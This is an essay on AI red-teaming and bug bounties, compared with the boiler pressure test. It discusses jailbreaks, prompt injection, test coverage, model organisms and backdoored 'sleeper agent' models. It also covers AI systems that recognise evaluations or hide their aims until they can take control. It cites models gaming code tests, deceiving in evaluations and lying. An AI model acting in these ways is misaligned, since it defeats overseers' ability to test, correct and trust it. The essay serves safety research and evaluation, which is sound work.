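# Red-teaming and bug bounties as a way to provoke AI failures before they cause harm

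## What it means to provoke a failure on purpose

Red-teaming is deliberately trying to make a system fail, to find its faults before others do. AI developers, governments and independent researchers now apply it to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and to agents, which are language models that can also use tools and act on a computer. Engineers broke things on purpose long before that. The hydrostatic test of a steam boiler is probably the clearest case, and the reasons it works suggest what to require of AI red-teaming.

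### The boiler test

The tester fills the boiler with water, raises the pressure above anything the boiler should meet in use, and looks for leaks. Under the rule of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, which the Wisconsin Legislature reproduces among its state regulations, the pressure must rise gradually to at least one and a half times the maximum working pressure. The stress in any part must stay below 90% of the level at which the metal permanently deforms, so that a sound boiler survives the test. The tester may then lower the pressure to the working level and inspect the boiler closely. The U.S. Congress set the same ratio, 165 to 110, for high-pressure boilers in an August 1852 act on the safety of steamboat passengers, which required inspectors to test boilers every year. Other rules use different ratios, but all of these rules set the ratio in advance. The Virginia Administrative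 Code, for example, under *Hydrostatic pressure tests*, allows no more than 1.25 times the working pressure unless the engineers' code provides otherwise.

That is possible because engineers know that pressure bursts boilers, and a pump can reproduce that pressure and exceed it by a chosen margin. The test also depends on the failure being harmless, or nearly so. Water barely compresses and so stores little energy, which means a boiler that splits during the test mostly just leaks. UKOPA (2025), a British pipeline operators' association, points out that testing with gas follows the same principles and gives the same results, but the stored energy makes any failure far more severe. *Air Power!* (2013), a safety bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), describes two such failures. In a test with compressed air, a flange gave way on a pipe about a metre across, killing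 one person and injuring 15. In a test with nitrogen, a pipeline failed and killed a worker.

Engineers noticed early that the test had limits even for boilers. The English boiler inspector Edward Marten, in *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (1872), reprinted his 1866 paper covering 1,046 explosions and 4,076 deaths. He assigned causes to 649 of the explosions, though he doubted many of the assignments, and attributed only 137 to excess pressure. He attributed most of the others to corrosion, bad construction, weak internal tubes or low water. He reported that dangerously corroded old boilers had passed the test at double their working pressure, because a boiler at work meets conditions that the test does not reproduce. He preferred frequent examination, inside and out. Babcock & Wilcox's *Steam* (1889) described boilers that passed the inspector's test and then exploded at a much lower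 pressure, and blamed uneven expansion of the metal. The book was the catalogue of a manufacturer selling a rival design, but its point agrees with Marten's. A trade article, Inspectioneering's *System Integrity Verification Through Pressure Testing* (2024), describes the same limit: a pass shows that the part did not leak during the test.

The number of lives the test saved is harder to estimate. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, an econometric study of American river steamboats, finds that the 1852 law sharply reduced explosions at first, but that boilers had been getting steadily safer per person-mile all along. The law also introduced professional inspectors and rules for safety valves, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the test.

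### Whether AI meets the same conditions

The load on a language model is whatever people and other programs send it, including questions in any language, long conversations, documents, web pages and the results of its own actions. No gauge measures this load, so testing a model at "one and a half times the working load" has no obvious meaning. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) contrasts AI with ordinary software, where a vulnerability tends to come from an isolated mistake such as a misconfigured access control. AI models fail in ways that people do not predict, and it is often unclear how a tester should look for a failure that emerges only in rare or critical situations.

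Chatbot failures are safer to provoke. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) reports that red-team exercises typically end as soon as harmful content appears, so the failure is only a piece of text that nobody has acted on. This is the nearest thing AI has to testing equipment with water. The paper also stresses a limitation: the exercise doesn't show whether a user could have done anything with the text, and few reports compare it with what a motivated person could manage with a web search. An agent, however, can fail by taking an action, and if it has access to real accounts or an open network, the test is only as harmless as the barriers around it. AIChE advises plant workers to think beforehand about what happens if the equipment fails the test, and that advice applies to testing agents with little change.

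Unlike a boiler, an AI model may recognize that it is being tested. This recognition, usually called evaluation awareness, may change how the model behaves. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, report that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

### The vocabulary

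People in the field do not agree on what red-teaming covers. The 2023 US presidential order on AI, no longer in force, defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) argue in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that this leaves out most of what matters, including which behaviours to look for, who should take part, and what should happen to the findings. They compared six exercises, five of them by AI developers on their own systems, and found goals ranging from national-security risks in particular to "harmful" behaviour in general. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that red-teaming was always meant to question a plan from its inception, including whether to build the system at all, and that companies that attack a finished model have kept only a small part of it. They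 may be right about the history, but most published results still come from red-teaming in the narrow sense of attacking a finished model.

A provoked failure is one that a tester causes on purpose, rather than one that happens in ordinary use. In automated red-teaming, software, usually another AI model, generates the attempts and scores the results. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the state of the art as a mix of automated and manual attacks. Automated red-teaming overlaps with benchmarking, which scores a model on a standard set of questions, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that this overlap makes the boundaries of red-teaming even harder to draw.

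Most large language models come with safeguards. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests, and some add a safety classifier, a separate model that screens requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past these safeguards. A narrow jailbreak works only for particular requests or in particular circumstances, while a universal jailbreak works across most harmful requests in a domain, such as questions about biological weapons. Each test organiser chooses how many questions out of the total must be answered to count as "most", so two claims about universal jailbreaks may not mean the same thing.

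Testers may be employees, contractors or outsiders. A bug bounty is a standing or time-limited offer to pay outsiders for faults they report. AI developers adopted the practice from software companies. In a competition, many people attack the same systems under the same rules, and the organisers rank the results or award prizes.

### Failures that someone forces and failures that nobody asked for

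A person who uses a jailbreak to get weapons instructions has forced the failure. A chatbot that gives a worried parent a wrong dose, or an agent that deletes files nobody asked it to delete, has failed without an adversary. Bengio and colleagues similarly distinguish malicious use from malfunctions, which include both unreliability and loss of control. Their remaining category, systemic risks, includes effects on the labour market, which attacking a model would not reveal. The 2023 order grouped the two kinds of failure together, listing discriminatory outputs, undesirable behaviours and the risks of misuse in one sentence.

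Failures that an adversary could force and failures that occur unprompted call for different tests. To find the first kind, a tester can act as the adversary. A jailbreak that works in the test proves that one exists, but it remains uncertain whether real attackers have more time, skill or motive than the tester had. To find the second kind, the tester has to reproduce the circumstances of ordinary use, which may be dull, long and hard to guess. If an agent does something destructive once in a million ordinary tasks, a tester who runs 10,000 of them has about a 1% chance of seeing it, while a service that handles ten million tasks a day will see it about ten times a day. The tester can try to provoke the failure with contrived temptations or conflicting instructions, but then has to argue that the agent's behaviour under that pressure is evidence of how it behaves without it.

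Sinha and colleagues observe that when a system is misaligned, meaning it acts autonomously in ways its developers did not intend, the software itself is the adversary. They suggest that the closest parallel in conventional security is the insider threat, an employee who turns on the organisation. A red team that imitates outside attackers could test such a system thoroughly and still miss the misalignment.

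### From war games to prize competitions

The "red" in red-teaming comes from a war game called *Kriegsspiel*. Majumdar and colleagues recount that the Prussian army adopted it in 1812 and played it on a table with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. Feffer and colleagues report that the US military formally used the term as early as the 1960s. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Department of Defense set up permanent red-team units, this time mainly to challenge its own assumptions.

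Computer security adopted the idea in the 1980s, when the National Security Agency used red teams to assess classified systems. The field has since developed rules of engagement, tools and procedures for disclosing faults responsibly, and Sinha and colleagues want AI red teams to join that system instead of inventing their own. Others hold that AI differs enough to need its own disclosure centres and bounties. A programmer can often fix a conventional vulnerability with a small code change, but many well-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix, so a red team may find a fault that the developer can only make harder to exploit.

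Published research on red-teaming language models dates largely from 2022. DeepMind used language models to attack its own model, Gopher. Anthropic paid crowdworkers to attack its models and released a dataset of 38,961 attempts. In the summer of 2023, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what Majumdar and colleagues call the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time, in which members of the public attacked models from several companies. One review that drew on the event, which *Comparison requires valid measurement* cites, still concluded that red-teaming "cannot effectively assess and mitigate the harms" that arise once people are using AI. Since 2024, developers have opened testing further to the public, with bounties for jailbreaks and competitions in which large numbers of outsiders attack the same models.

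### Coverage, and what to divide by

The Singapore Consensus calls red-teaming empirically effective at identifying vulnerabilities and adds that red teams sometimes miss them. People accept both claims but disagree about coverage, the share of failures that testing found first.

A share needs a denominator, and here there are two candidates. One is the failure space: all the ways a system could fail under the conditions it will meet, most of them unknown. The other is the set of failures that people go on to discover, through use, outside research or accident. (Neither should be confused with the attack success rate that many papers report, which divides successful attempts by attempts made. A tester can reach 90% by repeating one good trick.)

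Nobody can observe the full set of possible failures. It is not clear how to count them either, since a trick that works in fifty wordings and four languages might be one failure or two hundred. Any estimate of the percentage that testers have found therefore rests on assumptions about the failures nobody has seen. However, the failures that people discover later do leave a record, and it is possible to check whether testers had already found each one.

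Records of failures in use can understate or overstate the share of faults that testing found. Suppose testers find 40 faults in a model before release, and the developer repairs 30 of them and leaves 10. Over the next year, 20 faults come to light in use, including the 10 that the developer left and 10 that no tester had seen. Testing had found half of those 20. But that count leaves out the 30 repaired faults, and if users would have run into all of them, testing found 40 out of 50, or 80%. The count also leaves out faults that haven't surfaced. If the model had 1,000 faults in total before release, testing found 4% of them.

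An outsider will struggle to make even the first correction, because developers publish so little about what their testers found. The public could see specific examples of the harmful behaviour in only three of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined. Testers also tend to search where searching is easy. In one crowdsourced exercise, people under time pressure kept returning to the same area of risk because it reliably produced harmful answers. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) finds that the field as a whole similarly favours risks that are simple to measure, that regulators ask about or that have already caused a public scandal.

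Later discovery also misses failures, and some of them may be the same ones that testing missed. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) uses the term "threat-model coverage gap" for the difference between the population testers had in mind and the one that ends up using the system. It argues that the harms testing misses are concentrated in languages other than English and in non-Western settings. The paper compares this with medical trials that excluded women, which could be sound for the people they studied and still leave doctors ignorant about everyone else until somebody looked from outside the procedure. A fault that appears only in a language whose speakers have no one to report it to is part of the failure space but may never enter the record of discovered failures, in which case testing will seem to have covered more than it did.

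## The case that provoked failures can stand in for accidents

Some AI researchers think that developers can learn from provoked failures most of what they would otherwise have to learn from accidents. Each of them defends only part of the argument. Put together, it has four premises:

1. Testers can provoke the failures that matter before those failures occur in use.
2. Provoking them is cheap and harmless.
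3. The failures that testers find make up a large share of those that would have come later, or are at least representative of them.
4. Developers learn from what testers find and fix more than the single case.

If all four are true, nobody has to wait for an accident to learn what is wrong with a system.

The argument starts from how engineers correct mistakes. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose wrote that it is nearly impossible to get any complex system exactly right on the first try. Engineers deal with software bugs and design flaws in cars through a feedback loop, in which they evaluate how the system behaves, choose a correction and apply it. She was arguing against a halt to the development of more powerful AI, which would have left researchers with nothing stronger than OpenAI's GPT-4 to test their ideas on. Before 2020, she pointed out, people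 working on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend) had no general-purpose models to experiment with, and she judged that the theory they produced did little good and may have misled people.

### Making the important failures happen early

In 2023, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in *Model Organisms of Misalignment* that there was hardly any strong evidence for the failures that most worried alignment researchers. The main worry was AI systems that deceive their operators or the process that trains them. Hubinger and his colleagues proposed to produce such systems in the laboratory. In a talk, *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Hubinger compares this to studying a disease in mice. Researchers train a model to misbehave, or look for situations in which it already does, then work out how bad the behaviour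 would be and how to deal with it.

He also wants to use these models to check safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. If a method for establishing safety passes a model that researchers corrupted on purpose, the method doesn't work.

AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), a podcast interview, covers two papers from the programme, *Sleeper Agents* and *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. The models in *Sleeper Agents* behaved well until a particular cue appeared, and standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. It is better to learn this from an experiment than from an accident. The interview also discusses whether a model that researchers trained to deceive resembles one that came to deceive by itself. A later reviewer of *Model organisms of misalignment* on the forum LessWrong called this class of experiment "very fruitful".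 Still, a model organism shows only that a kind of failure is possible, not whether a particular product has it, which is what a red team wants to know.

Hubinger continues to support the method, though he is not optimistic about alignment as a whole. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he considers most current language models pretty well aligned but still recommends model organisms to gain time to study problems close to the hard ones.

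Belrose takes a narrower view than most red teams of which failures matter. She argues that people who cite jailbreaks as evidence of misalignment confuse alignment with adversarial robustness, meaning resistance to deliberate manipulation. Even the best humans can be manipulated. She adds that too much resistance may be harmful, because a model could come to treat its own users as adversaries. If she is right, much of what red teams and bounties collect is weak evidence for or against alignment. It still matters for misuse, because people may be able to get weapons instructions even from an aligned model.

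### What a tester can do with a model and not with a boiler

Quintin Pope and Belrose argue in their late 2023 essay, *AI is easy to control*, that AIs are easy to test. They write that researchers, unlike psychologists studying people, can run large numbers of experiments on an AI in varied simulated environments, compare how it behaves with and without a given change, and reset its memory each time. Resetting the memory, in their account, makes the experiments perfectly reproducible and keeps the AI from adapting to the experimenters. Byrnes (2023), a safety researcher who disagrees with much of the essay, quotes this passage in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*.

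A tester can, in principle, replay a language model's failure exactly, which engineers can't do with boilers or bridges. The model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and its answer depends on the weights, the input and some random choices along the way. A tester who holds all of these fixed can reproduce the failure, then change one thing at a time to see what made the difference. Marten, the boiler inspector, could not rerun an explosion and doubted many of the causes he assigned.

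Testers can also run many copies at once. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 tasks, a tester needs about 30,000 tasks. At a minute each, one copy would take three weeks and a thousand copies half an hour. (This assumes that the test tasks resemble the ones users will set, which is the hard part.)

Copies of an AI model share the same weights, so a fault that testers find in one copy exists in all of them. Boilers have to be tested one by one because each has its own seams and corrosion. A developer who runs the model as a service can also replace every copy at once, while a boiler maker couldn't repair every boiler in the country overnight. But a fault that testers missed is also in every copy, and the developer can't recall copies that people have downloaded to their own machines.

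In practice, replaying a failure may explain less than Pope and Belrose's account suggests. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's AI red team. When the team finds a prompt that elicits a harmful answer, it may not know how often the prompt works, why it works or which other prompts would do the same. Repeating the prompt helps the team estimate how often it works. To check an image generator for gender bias, the team sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand. It needed specialists to assess answers about medicine, cybersecurity or weapons, and copying the model does not reduce the time they need.

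Byrnes objects that resetting works only because current language models do not change their own weights as they think. He expects the most powerful future systems to learn continuously, as brains do. Even reading a newspaper would change such a system slightly, leaving every earlier experiment on it open to question. Experimenters could let copies learn in different surroundings and then test them again, but they would have to guess what the system was going to learn. Byrnes concedes that many of the essay's optimistic claims seem plausible for AI trained much like today's models, but he finds the pessimistic accounts of that case plausible too.

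Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that jailbreaking most models cost little, which helps attackers as well as testers. As for harm, Pope and Belrose have simulations in mind, where a failure hurts nobody unless an agent escapes.

### Whether the failures found resemble the rest

A team could provoke failures cheaply for years and learn little about the ones that will matter. The argument therefore holds only if the team's findings cover most later failures or are representative of them. A polling company can learn about a whole country by questioning two thousand people because it chooses them more or less at random. Red teams choose attacks they expect to work, which is sensible for finding faults but makes the failures they find a poor sample.

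The optimists defend this premise less directly than their others. Pope and Belrose refer to a variety of environments, but variety alone doesn't make a sample representative. Bullwinkel and colleagues use automated tools to cover more of the possible risks, but they don't claim to cover any particular share of them.

Optimists instead appeal to gradual progress. Belrose argues that if each new AI is only modestly more powerful than the last, developers will have time to evaluate and correct it, and they can use well-tested models from the previous generation to help. The failures of one generation would then be a fair guide to those of the next, because little would have changed in between. She accepts that this reasoning fails if capabilities jump, and attributes almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment to such jumps, which she considered unlikely. The sceptical reply in *Quick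 takes on AI is easy to control* is that a simulation is only as good as the theory behind it.

OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment rests on a similar idea. The company releases increasingly capable models and applies what it learns from people's use of each one to the next. In an interview quoted by Belrose, Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the only way he knew to solve alignment was "iterating our way through it", learning early and limiting the number of situations that allow only one attempt. Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, also listed iteration among his reasons for optimism in a 2022 post reproduced by Longterm Wiki, but he warned that aligning systems smarter than people would look very different from aligning the models of the time.

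However, iterative deployment doesn't fit well with the rest of the argument, because it relies on some failures occurring early in use, while they are small enough to recover from. That may well be a reasonable policy, but a developer who adopts it accepts that tests before release will miss some failures, and some of those will harm the first users.

Leike, who has since moved to Anthropic, remains optimistic, writing in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the problem "increasingly looks solvable". He first lists worrying behaviour in early models whose training relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet gamed the tests meant to check its code, OpenAI's o1 deceived at high rates in evaluations, and OpenAI's o3 lied a lot. These examples give gradualism some support, since the faults became visible in models that could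 do less damage than their successors, but they do not show that every serious fault will appear early in a milder form.

### Fixing more than the single case

Belrose expects fixes to generalize because developers can read and change everything inside a model. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts each weight so that the model scores slightly better. She argues that a model can hardly trick this process. If it were secretly planning to kill someone, training would almost surely weaken the plan, because the plan would contribute nothing to the model's score. On this account, correcting a bad answer changes whatever inside the model produced it, which should also prevent other bad answers with the same source.

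Byrnes answers that people can keep a secret desire for years without their brains erasing it, so learning does not always remove what a plan does not need. He also distinguishes having access to the numbers from understanding them. If an aircraft behaves oddly in unusually low air pressure, its designers can probably explain why before long, whereas explaining why a language model wrote "apple" and not "banana" might take decades. This second point seems to me the more serious difficulty for the premise.

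Engineers have traditionally generalised from an accident by finding its mechanism. An AI developer can often train a failure away without knowing the mechanism, and then has to test whether the fix works beyond the training examples.

Microsoft's experience offers evidence on both sides. Developers had trained its Phi-3.5 models for safety only in English, yet Bullwinkel and colleagues found that refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. They left open whether this holds for less widely used languages. In another operation, they found that a model that accepted both pictures and text often complied with harmful requests placed in pictures, though it usually refused the same requests in text.

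Some fixes are general because they do not depend on the model. The same team found that an outdated component in a video-processing application could give an attacker access to internal systems. The developers updated the component and also isolated it from the network, which gives some protection against similar undiscovered faults.

Developers must also make the repairs. Byrnes points out that people might not use an easy technical solution even if one existed. Leike agrees on this point, and told Transformer for its article *No, alignment isn’t solved* that somebody still has to do the work of solving a solvable problem.

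### Why the conclusion needs every premise, and what needs less

If testers cannot provoke an important kind of failure, perhaps because it develops only over months of use, developers will still have to learn about it from accidents. A test that does real damage is itself an accident, and if tests cost too much, developers will run too few of them.

The premises about coverage and repair depend on each other. Suppose a model has 1,000 faults, in 20 families of 50, and testers find 40 of them, including at least one from each family. If each repair fixes a whole family, all 1,000 faults disappear, but if each repair fixes only the fault that testers found, 960 remain. If all 40 come from just two families, fixing both families still leaves 900. A small sample is enough only when it is representative and the repairs are general. Without general repairs, testers have to find nearly every fault.

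The claim that testing lowers the number of accidents is much weaker, because it doesn't require the faults found to be representative of anything. Even in the worst of these cases, 40 faults are gone, and users will have fewer accidents if any of them would have caused one. The claim does require that the tests prevent more harm than they do, and that the repairs remove more problems than they introduce.

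Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair, which Microsoft used on its Phi-3 models, and warn that repairs can create new risks. They do not expect this work to be finished, because they cite theoretical work showing that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. Training can therefore make jailbreaks harder but not impossible. Their aim is to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. They expect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the AI reads, to be largely contained but never eliminated, like the buffer overflow, an old class of memory error.

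Even this weaker claim is that there are fewer accidents than there would have been without testing, not fewer than last year. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes models as becoming better aligned as they become more capable, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. If the failure rate halves while use grows tenfold, there will be five times as many accidents, even though testing may have prevented many more. The claim is also only about the number of accidents, not their severity, so it would hold for a developer who prevented ninety-nine embarrassing answers but missed one catastrophe.

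## The case that testing misses the failures that matter

Testing can prevent many embarrassing answers and still miss a catastrophe, for several unrelated reasons. The system may have more faults than anyone could search through. The catastrophe may be one that testers can't provoke without causing the harm itself. Or the testers may never have looked in the right place because their employer had other risks in mind. These problems need different solutions. Hiring more testers helps with a long search, but not with a system that behaves well until it has a real opportunity to do harm.

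### One fault is enough for an attacker

One successful jailbreak proves that a model has a weakness, but if testers fail for a month, they have proved only that their methods found nothing in that time. An attacker needs only one serious fault, so the defender has to find them all. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson worked out how large the attacker's advantage could be.

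Anderson imagines a large product, such as Windows 2000, with 1,000,000 bugs, each of which turns up on average once in 1,000,000,000 hours of testing. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, wants to break into a British Army computer to get the list of informers in Belfast. He has a day job, so he can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who has to stop him, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and information from allied governments, which together give him the equivalent of 10,000,000 hours of testing a year.

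A million bugs that each turn up once in a billion hours yield one bug per thousand hours of testing, so Paddy can expect to find one in his first year. Brian can expect to find 10,000. The chance that Brian has found Paddy's bug is 1 − e^(−0.01), or about 1%, where 0.01 is Brian's ten million hours divided by the billion hours that any one bug takes to appear. Anderson printed larger numbers, which do not follow from the rates he gave:

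| | Anderson's figure | From his stated rates | If Brian had 100 million hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs Brian finds in a year | 100,000 | about 10,000 | about 95,000 |
| Chance he has Paddy's bug after one year | 10% | about 1% | about 9.5% |
| Chance he has it after ten years | certain | about 9.5% | about 63% |

He may have dropped a zero from Brian's hours. The correction strengthens his argument. At the stated rates, Paddy has found about ten bugs after ten years. Brian can expect to know one of them, and there is more than a one-in-three chance that he knows none.

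The 1% depends only on how long Brian searches and how rarely each bug appears, not on Paddy's hours. For an even chance of finding Paddy's bug within the year, Brian would need almost 700 million hours, or about 700,000 times as many as Paddy.

The bugs Brian finds also have to reach someone who will act on them. At ten thousand bugs a year, he would send 27 reports a day, and Anderson expects Microsoft to end up blocking his messages. Other people find bugs and keep them secret. A US intelligence agency that discovers a way into Windows, Anderson writes, can protect 250 million Americans by reporting it, or keep quiet and use it against 400 million Europeans and 100 million Japanese. If the agency keeps quiet, its hours of testing add nothing to Brian's total.

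### Fewer faults, easier faults, and faults that share a fix

Anderson considered several ways out of this problem. Perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security. Paddy would then need a hundred volunteers to find one critical bug in a year, which Anderson thinks makes only a slight difference. Brian's chance of having found the same bug is still 1%, because having fewer critical bugs does not make any one of them easier to find. But if there are few enough, attackers will struggle to find any. With only ten, they would need 100 million hours on average to find one, which is ten times the hours Brian has in a year and more than most attackers could manage. The product would be fairly safe, even though Brian would probably not have found any of the ten.

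Fixing a whole class of bugs helps much more. Anderson suggests that if half the critical bugs are stack overflows (memory-handling errors), a new compiler might remove them all. The chance that Paddy's bug is gone would then rise from 1% to just over 50%, whether or not Brian ever saw it. This is probably the best answer to the calculation, but it requires the kind of general repair that the optimists count on, and many weaknesses of AI models still have no such repair.

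Engineers can also make the critical part of a system small enough that they can find all its bugs. Anderson says that people understood this by the early 1970s, but he did not expect software companies to do it, because it would make life harder for developers who write applications for their software. An AI product's safety classifier checks every request, but it isn't small in this sense, because it has to judge the same unlimited variety of wording as the model behind it.

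Anderson's example also makes every bug equally hard to find, which is surely wrong. Suppose one bug turns up once in a million hours of testing instead of once in a billion. Brian is almost certain to find it within the year, while Paddy has about one chance in a thousand. A well-funded defender therefore finds the easy bugs before a part-time attacker does, and the attacker has to rely on the rare ones. Each rare bug is very unlikely to appear, but there are so many that he will probably find one. Red teams will catch most of the severe faults in AI models if those faults are mostly easy to find, but they may not be, since a fault that rarely turns up can still do serious harm.

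Paddy needs only one bug because he wants one document and can leave once he has it. A narrow jailbreak may give an attacker a single answer, but someone who wants a model's help with a long, dangerous project may need a universal jailbreak or many narrow ones. A developer who runs the model as a service can also watch for these attempts and block a jailbreak partway through the project, so the attacker may have to find another while the developer is watching.

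### Failures that nobody can safely provoke

Given enough hours, Brian could have found Paddy's bug, but some researchers think no amount of testing would reveal the most serious AI failures before they cause harm.

The argument concerns systems capable enough to cause a catastrophe on their own. Such a system might acquire aims that its developers did not intend, and work out that they would retrain it or shut it down if they knew. It would then have a reason to behave well for as long as they could stop it, so it would pass the same tests as a safe system. The two would act differently if they had a real chance to take control, but a tester can't offer that chance because a system that failed the test would cause the catastrophe.

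In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of dangers, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that people will have to succeed on the "first critical try", the first time they operate an AI at a dangerous level of intelligence, and that they will be using immature methods. He does not claim that any of the difficulties would be impossible to overcome with a hundred years and unlimited attempts. His example is neural networks, which researchers mostly built for decades with a mathematical function called the sigmoid before they discovered, validated and popularised the ReLU, a simple function that works better. Nobody working on alignment has what he calls the "Textbook From The Future", which would list the simple solutions that turn out to work.

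Belrose and Yudkowsky agree that engineers learn by trying, failing and correcting, but they disagree about whether that will still be possible with the systems that matter most.

The argument depends on systems being very good at deception, not just deceptive. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new system is hiding its aims, and suppose that an honest system passes every test. If a system with hidden aims revealed them in one test out of ten, 50 independent tests without an incident would reduce the 10% to less than 0.1%. If it never revealed them, the figure would stay at 10% however many tests the system passed. The reduction also depends on the tests being independent. A system that recognises one test may well recognise them all, in which case 50 passes provide little more evidence than one.

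The best reply is that AI systems are unlikely to become perfect deceivers all at once. A model that has just begun to hide things will presumably do it badly, so testers can catch it while it is too weak to do much harm. The misbehaviour Leike listed in earlier models could be a warning of this kind. Researchers also don't have to wait for warnings, because they can build artificial set-ups in which a model appears to have a chance to do damage, or try their methods on model organisms like Hubinger's.

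Pessimists can answer that developers may learn the wrong lesson from the warnings. A developer who trains a model until the visible lying stops may have made it honest or taught it to lie less visibly, and the test results would look the same either way. The *Sleeper Agents* experiment gives this worry some experimental support, since standard safety training left a hidden behaviour in place, although the researchers had planted it themselves. Similarly, whether a smoke alarm that responds to canned smoke would work in a fire depends on how alike the two kinds of smoke are.

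Some optimists would say that never giving one system enough access to do irreversible harm can make the final test unnecessary. That seems sensible but incomplete. Pessimists usually answer that a system much more capable than people could do a great deal through almost any channel they left open.

This objection applies only to systems that hide their aims on purpose and to failures that nobody recovers from. It does not apply to leaks of private information, bad medical advice or most jailbreaks. Nor does it apply to every catastrophe, because a red team can find out whether a model gives instructions for a weapon without anybody building one. For the failures it does cover, a clean test record is weak evidence, and a longer clean record may not be much stronger.

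### Testing what the organisation already had in mind

The remaining objection is about testers and their employers, and it applies even without a clever attacker or a deceptive AI. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research institute Data & Society, draws on 26 interviews and three public red-teaming events. A security practitioner it calls Will said that "red teams are for the stuff you haven't considered," but that much of what people call AI red-teaming is just scanning for normal problems that somebody should have dealt with before release.

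Red-teaming is sometimes limited to checking for listed words, which can miss harmful output that contains none of them. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it. One worked on a social media company's comment-writing bot, where each of the four team members watched for a different set of keywords and their discussions did not go beyond the lists. Another, an outside expert on a government chatbot, received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the bot would repeat them. An engineer at an online retailer said her company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry because it expected regulators to go after the worst.

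Feffer and colleagues surveyed 104 papers on red-teaming and jailbreaks and found that 69 dealt only with risks whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech. Only 19 dealt solely with risks that nearly everyone agrees are unacceptable, such as leaks of private information. The survey dates from early 2024, so the proportions may have changed.

Testing also tends to come late. In 11 of the interviews by Ren and colleagues, it began after developers had built the software, and in four it sometimes came just before release. By then a fault in the basic design is very expensive to fix, and managers have a reason not to want to hear about it. One interviewee's team discovered that it could interrupt the sensors feeding a weather-prediction system, and that the defenders could not fix the weakness. The managers were furious and ordered the team to stop. Another tester recalled that on the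 fifth day of an exercise his boss hinted that they should let the defending team win, to avoid a lot of trouble later. Small faults still get fixed because fixing them is cheap, but testers under this kind of pressure learn not to pursue faults in the basic design.

Most of the practitioners who spoke to Singh and colleagues defended late testing. One argued that nobody knows exactly what the product is or how people will use it until near the end of development. Another said that her team ran a full exercise only for major releases, because doing it for every change would cost too much and slow down experiments. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights also has its last chance to withhold a dangerous capability just before release. An auditing expert, whom Singh and colleagues call David, disagreed with the emphasis on testing before release. He said that people trying to break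 a product aren't using it as they would in daily life, and that the harms that matter depend on what people really do. He wanted imaginative testing before release and then a study of real users. Singh and colleagues also warn that a collection of red-team attacks doesn't show how often a model fails in normal use.

It also matters who does the testing. On one government project in the study by Ren and colleagues, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers, and on another the whole red team was four part-time interns. One interviewee said that employees who know how a model was trained tend to look for faults along the same lines and become less creative. However, people with no idea how models work don't know where to start. Singh and colleagues describe red-teaming as a balance between being captured by an institution and being irrelevant to it.

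None of this requires bad faith. Anderson noted in 2001 that in markets where an early lead tends to last, it is rational for a company to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". He also noted that American banks, which had to prove that a customer who disputed a cash-machine withdrawal was mistaken or lying, suffered much less fraud than British, Norwegian and Dutch banks, whose customers had to prove the bank wrong. The American banks also spent less on security, but they spent it more effectively. When an AI fails, some of the harm falls on users and strangers, so a developer who pays for testing doesn't bear all the harm from the failures that testing misses.

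### How much of this is theatre

Feffer and colleagues think that offering red-teaming as an answer to every possible risk comes close to "security theater". People sometimes quote that phrase, which appears in the paper's title, as a verdict on red-teaming in general, but the researchers also think companies may be using red-teaming effectively in private. All six exercises they examined found problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision not to release the model. The fixes were often so vague that outsiders couldn't tell whether they worked. The researchers warn that red-teaming could become a stamp of approval under these conditions.

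In all six cases, though, red-teaming also revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seem to have missed, and two of the exercises went on for six or seven months before release. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that red-teaming is only for show. The absence of cancelled releases proves little by itself, because releasing a model after repairs may be the right decision. It would be more worrying if developers kept releasing models with severe faults that they knew about and had not repaired.

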